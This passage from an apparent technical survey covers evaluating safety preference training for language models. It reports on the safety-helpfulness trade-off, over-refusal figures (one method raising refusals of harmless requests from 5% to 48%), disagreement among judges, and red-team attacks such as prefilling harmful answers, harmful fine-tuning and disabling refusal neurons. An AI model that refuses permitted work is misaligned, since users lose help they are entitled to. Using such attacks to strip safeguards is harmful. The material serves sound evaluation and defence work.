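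The results from GPT-5.1, which was told to put harmlessness first, are less uniform. RACO won 79% of comparisons in one setting but only 43% in another. The published percentages are consistent with 166 comparisons each, which would make the standard error about four percentage points, so several of the results close to 50% don't show a difference.

Nguyen and colleagues report that BSO moves the frontier outwards on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. One point per method can't establish that, because another method might do as well at a different setting. They also tried eight values of $C$ and six of $\lambda$ on the smaller model, and the main chart uses the best. BSO may well be better than SafeDPO, but a fair test would tune both equally. It would also include harmless prompts, because neither axis of the chart measures over-refusal.

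The choice of scorer can change the ranking too. When Kim and colleagues used the first reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, the Safe RLHF policy scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO only 1.3. Those scorers were nearly identical to the ones the Safe RLHF policy had trained against. With independent scorers, the Safe RLHF policy's large lead disappeared.

### Is there a safety-helpfulness ceiling?

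Huang and colleagues argue that better weights and losses can only move a model along a fixed frontier, because the prompts limit what it can achieve. They call this limit a ceiling. For example, a prompt with a single harmful purpose leaves little room for a response that is both safe and helpful.

To test this, they sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt and had judge models score them. On harmful prompts, more than 30% of responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing more samples didn't change the distribution. They then trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on pairs selected from each pool. The preferred response was the highest-scoring safe one, and the dispreferred response was the lowest-scoring unsafe one, if there was one.

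| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO for both, 16 samples | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| DPO for both, 32 samples | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| DPO for both, 64 samples | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Training for both objectives made the model more helpful and more harmless than the SFT model, so the two goals were far from zero-sum. The model remained about 14 points behind the one trained only for helpfulness, and this gap is the supposed ceiling.

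Neither result shows that the prompts cause the gap. Drawing more samples from the same model gives a more precise estimate of its score distribution but doesn't change the distribution itself, so only the best sample should improve. The lack of progress from 16 to 64 samples could also come from how the pairs were selected. Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with the worst and found no benefit from larger pools, even on ordinary chat prompts that had no conflict with safety.

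The proposed remedy, multi-objective reward assimilation (MORA), finds prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is low and has a language model rewrite each one to include a request with a different purpose. For example, a request for Jane's home address might become "I've lost touch with Jane. What's her address, and how should I word a letter to her?" A response can now withhold the address and still help with the letter. MORA keeps versions of the prompt that produce both acceptable and unacceptable responses, selects the one with the widest reward gap, and makes a preference pair from it. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6% in overall reward when they trained for all objectives at once.

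MORA could be a good way to get more examples of C. But it makes the request easier to satisfy without resolving the original conflict, since a response must still either disclose Jane's address or withhold it. If training on rewritten prompts also improves responses to unchanged ones, the model was already capable of better responses to them. The limit would then lie in the training data rather than in the prompts, which is a more hopeful conclusion.

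Other evidence suggests that at least part of the gap is of this kind. The phishing request has a single harmful purpose, yet the refusal with an alternative scored 11.8 for helpfulness and the bare refusal scored −5.1. The cost model rated both as safe. Labels can also make helpfulness and harmlessness appear to conflict when they don't, as with the Silk Road answers, or change the size of the conflict, as when the human raters ignored safety in judging helpfulness. The request for the senator's address creates a real conflict, because the user wants the information that the response should withhold.

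A reinforcement learning method can reduce the conflict by using different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, so that helpfulness never raises the reward for a harmful answer. This requires reliably labelling every prompt as harmful or harmless, and it can identify the better refusal between B and C only if the reward for harmful prompts also measures the quality of the help.

To separate real conflicts from poor labels, researchers could have people write the best safe response to each harmful prompt, then have others rate it for helpfulness under both definitions. If these responses scored well, the model would need better examples. If they scored badly only when the raters ignored safety, the definition of helpfulness would be causing the conflict. Huang and colleagues sampled responses only from the model, so their test can't show whether the limit comes from the prompt or the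 model.

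## Checking what the trained model has learned

A developer can catch some faults during training and others only by testing the finished model. The training curves are the first thing to check, because they can save the cost of completing a bad run.

### During training

The log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses need separate curves, for both training and held-out pairs. Even then, averaging over the whole dataset can hide opposing changes. If half the preferred responses are refusals and half are helpful answers, the average stays flat when the log-probability of the refusals falls by 10 and that of the answers rises by 10. Separate curves for harmful and harmless requests would show the drop, which may mean the model is losing its refusals.

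A loss that falls almost to zero within a few steps, as in the failed recipe that Wang and colleagues examined, is a reason to stop and inspect the pairs. The pairs may be faulty, or the responses may simply differ very clearly in safety. To find out, the developer can measure the margin on held-out pairs in which one model wrote both the safe and the harmful response. If the margin is large on the training pairs but close to zero on these, the policy has probably learned to recognise who wrote a response.

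### Three measurements after training

After training, a developer should measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and general helpfulness on the same version of the model, because any one of them can improve at the expense of another. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested Deep Refusal, another group's safety training method, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method cut the share of disguised harmful requests that the model fulfilled from 48% to 22%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 48%. Scores on two common-sense tests, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, went up by 5 and 8 points. Such tests rarely give a model any reason to refuse, so a developer who relied on them to measure helpfulness would have missed the rise in over-refusal.

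Four benchmarks recur in this research, and papers from 2026 still use all of them.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the score measures | A useless model that scores perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 440 unsafe requests, each also in 20 reworded forms | Share of requests the model fulfils | One that refuses everything |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests in six categories | How specific and convincing the harmful answers are, from 0 to 1 | One that refuses everything or writes nonsense |
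| HarmBench | Harmful requests, often combined with automated attacks | Share of answers that a classifier counts as harmful | One that refuses everything |
| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast | Share of harmless requests the model refuses | One that answers everything |

Razin and colleagues used a version of SORRY-Bench with 450 requests. None of these scores distinguishes a flat refusal (B) from a response that declines and helps (C). A developer who trained a model to prefer C needs an extra test, such as having people compare the model's refusals before and after training.

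A benchmark also becomes less informative once its prompts enter the training data. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained on 150 of XSTest's harmless prompts and tested on the other 100, so their model had not seen the test prompts but had trained on similar ones. Circuit Breaker, one of the methods they compared against, used all of XSTest in training, so its 4% over-refusal rate is hard to interpret.

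### How the scorer affects the result

One Mistral model in the comparison by Wang and colleagues had an attack success rate of 0.89 by keyword matching and 0.03 according to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's strict cutoff doesn't explain the gap, because the average score over 100 replies was 1.15, so at most one further reply can have scored 3 or 4. Nearly all the replies that keyword matching counted as attacks were therefore harmless but lacked a stock refusal phrase.

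*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses to an automated attack. People judged 48 of these responses, or 4.6%, to be successful attacks. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table shows the errors of four evaluators, with rates calculated from the published counts.

| Evaluator | Successful attacks missed | Other responses wrongly counted | Resulting attack success rate |
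|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is one point above the human rate, but it found just 13 of the 48 successful attacks. The rates are close because its false positives nearly cancelled out the attacks it missed. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable.

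The measured rate also depends on the cutoff score. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5, and its rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only 5s did. For another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate barely changed with the cutoff because most scores were at the two ends of the scale.

Some judges disagree because they measure different things. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) applied seven current judges to the same data and found an agreement of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. StrongREJECT's scorer measures how far an answer helps with the harmful request, whereas Llama Guard classifies text by forbidden category. Llama Guard could therefore flag an insulting but useless answer that StrongREJECT's scorer would give a low score.

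The study settles disagreements by majority vote, but a majority can be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that for several kinds of harmful behaviour, judges agreed almost unanimously and still contradicted human labels. People therefore need to check some of the responses, ideally starting with those on which the judges disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the evaluators split on only 112 responses, but these included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Checking a small random sample of the unanimous cases can then reveal errors that the judges share.

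### More than one attempt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. In *MCP Safety Training*, each model responded ten times to every disguised attack on the tools it could operate. The strict refusal rate counts only the attacks that the model refused all ten times. The average refusal rate was 4.1 times the strict rate before DPO and 3.8 times after it.

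Even a very safe model can have a wide gap between the share of attacks it refuses by majority vote and the share it refuses every time. Llama-3.1-8B, after DPO and with relevant training examples added to each request, refused 97% of attempts on average. Over ten attempts per attack, it refused 99.1% of attacks by majority vote but only 79.8% every time, so about one attack in five succeeded at least once.

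If every attack had the same 3% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the model would have refused all ten attempts only 74% of the time. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on particular requests. A developer should therefore look at the refusal rate for each request. Requests with mixed results can also supply new preference pairs.

The average rate estimates how often a single request gets a harmful answer. The strict rate is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, especially if one success is enough, as when the attacker wants a private address or access to a computer. The strict rate also depends on the number of attempts, which a developer should always report. A response with a 1% chance of appearing on each attempt has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100.

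The number of prompts also limits what a test can show. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of producing no failures on 100 prompts.

### Whether DPO removes toxic features

A model can pass all these tests and still retain the harmful behaviour in a form that a small change would bring back. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence of this in GPT-2 Medium, a model that continues text and has no chat training. Many of its neurons add a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues identified the 128 neurons whose vectors pointed most strongly towards toxic language.

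Lee and colleagues then used DPO to train the model to prefer ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of parameters, including the toxic vectors, pointed in almost the same direction as before. The neurons had become less active because small changes throughout the model moved its internal state away from the region that triggered them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic features without removing them. They could make the model toxic again by reactivating those features. The conference version of the paper also covers Llama-2-7B.

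Later work confirmed that DPO changes the parameters very little but revised the explanation of its effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity in the DPO-trained version and left everything else unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

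The rest of the effect was spread across the network. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted towards less toxic output, and the others shifted towards more toxic output. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of only the first group, they reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama-3.1-8B and more than all of it in Mistral-7B. It is unsurprising that the effect could exceed DPO's, because they left out the neurons that made the output more toxic.

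Both studies measured toxic language in text continuations, so they provide only indirect evidence about how a chat model refuses a request.

### Whether safety goes beyond the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training, and it answered harmfully 69% of the time. When they made its replies begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2%. A model trained only on ordinary text can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed on standard tests by making the opening words of a refusal more likely and changing little else.

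Safety-trained models seemed to have taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared them, token by token on harmful answers, with the same models before safety training, and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. When given the start of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it, and the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer. Further training on harmful examples also removed the protection quickly, raising the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates.

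The DPO loss permits the same shortcut. When C is the preferred response and A (which gives the address) is the rejected one, a large change in the probabilities of the opening words can lower the loss with little change to later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof, for both SFT and DPO, that if a model tends to continue a response the way it began, the gradients at later tokens are small and training leaves their probabilities close to the original model's.

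However, how far into a response the change reaches depends on the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe response becomes. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, log-probability fell by an average of 3.3 per token with the baseline training and 9.0 with staged training. A fall of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even the baseline affected more than the opening of the response. But these figures apply to particular harmful wordings, and a paraphrase could have gained some of the lost probability.

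Other methods make the model assess safety explicitly. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025), the model judges both the request and its own text as it writes. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment and commits to a decision before it replies. Training changed this model most around the decision, and the difference faded afterwards. The important change was still concentrated in a limited part of the output, but it came after the model had considered the request.

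To check how deep a model's safety training goes, a developer can compare the model with the reference model at each position in a set of harmful answers. The developer can also test whether the model stops when a harmful answer has already begun, a situation DOOR trains for directly. The safety tests should be repeated after any later fine-tuning, because Zhang and colleagues found with NEST that even harmless data can undo most of the safety training.

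### Whether safety depends on a few neurons

Someone who can download a model's parameters can also alter its internals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested an attack that disables the neurons most involved in refusals, about 5% of those in the targeted layers. Across four chat models, the resulting StrongREJECT scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, based on the most harmful of five answers to each request.

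This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that DPO's effect on toxicity is widely distributed, because the experiments differ in scale. Yang and colleagues changed fewer than 0.05% of neurons when they tested the toxic ones. Disabling a part can also break a mechanism even when many other parts contribute to it.

Addition by Subtraction, the method after which the paper is named, disables the refusal neurons gradually during DPO, so that the model has to learn to refuse without them, and then restores them. The same attack became much less effective:

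| Model | StrongREJECT score under attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 |

Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered Gemma's score only to 0.52, so most of the gain came from disabling the neurons during training. The method also helped against disguised requests, an attack that requires no access to the model's parameters. Across ten kinds of rewording from SORRY-Bench, the share of requests Llama-3-8B fulfilled fell from 48% to 18%.

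When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko let the attacker disable three times as many neurons, the StrongREJECT scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. That is encouraging, but the low scores may partly reflect damage to the model's general ability. Disabling so many neurons can cause such damage, and StrongREJECT gives low scores to both refusals and incompetent answers. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also excluded attacks that retrain the model on harmful data, so the method may not protect against the rapid loss of safety that Qi and colleagues observed.

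### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss near zero within a few steps | A shortcut, such as different authors for preferred and dispreferred responses | Measure the margin on pairs with a single author |
| Preferred responses lose probability | Likelihood displacement | Read fresh samples to see what has replaced them |
| Fewer harmful answers but more refusals on XSTest | The model refuses by topic or keyword | Test harmless requests that closely match the harmful training prompts |
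| Keyword matching and a model judge disagree | Unusual refusals, or harmful answers that contain a refusal phrase | Have people label the disputed responses |
| High average refusal rate but low strict rate | A group of requests that the model refuses only sometimes | Sample those requests more often and make new pairs from them |
| The model refuses normally but continues a harmful answer once it has begun | Training changed mainly the opening words | Compare token probabilities with the reference model at later positions |
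| Safety falls after harmless fine-tuning | Refusals that later training easily overwrites | Repeat all three measurements after each stage of training |
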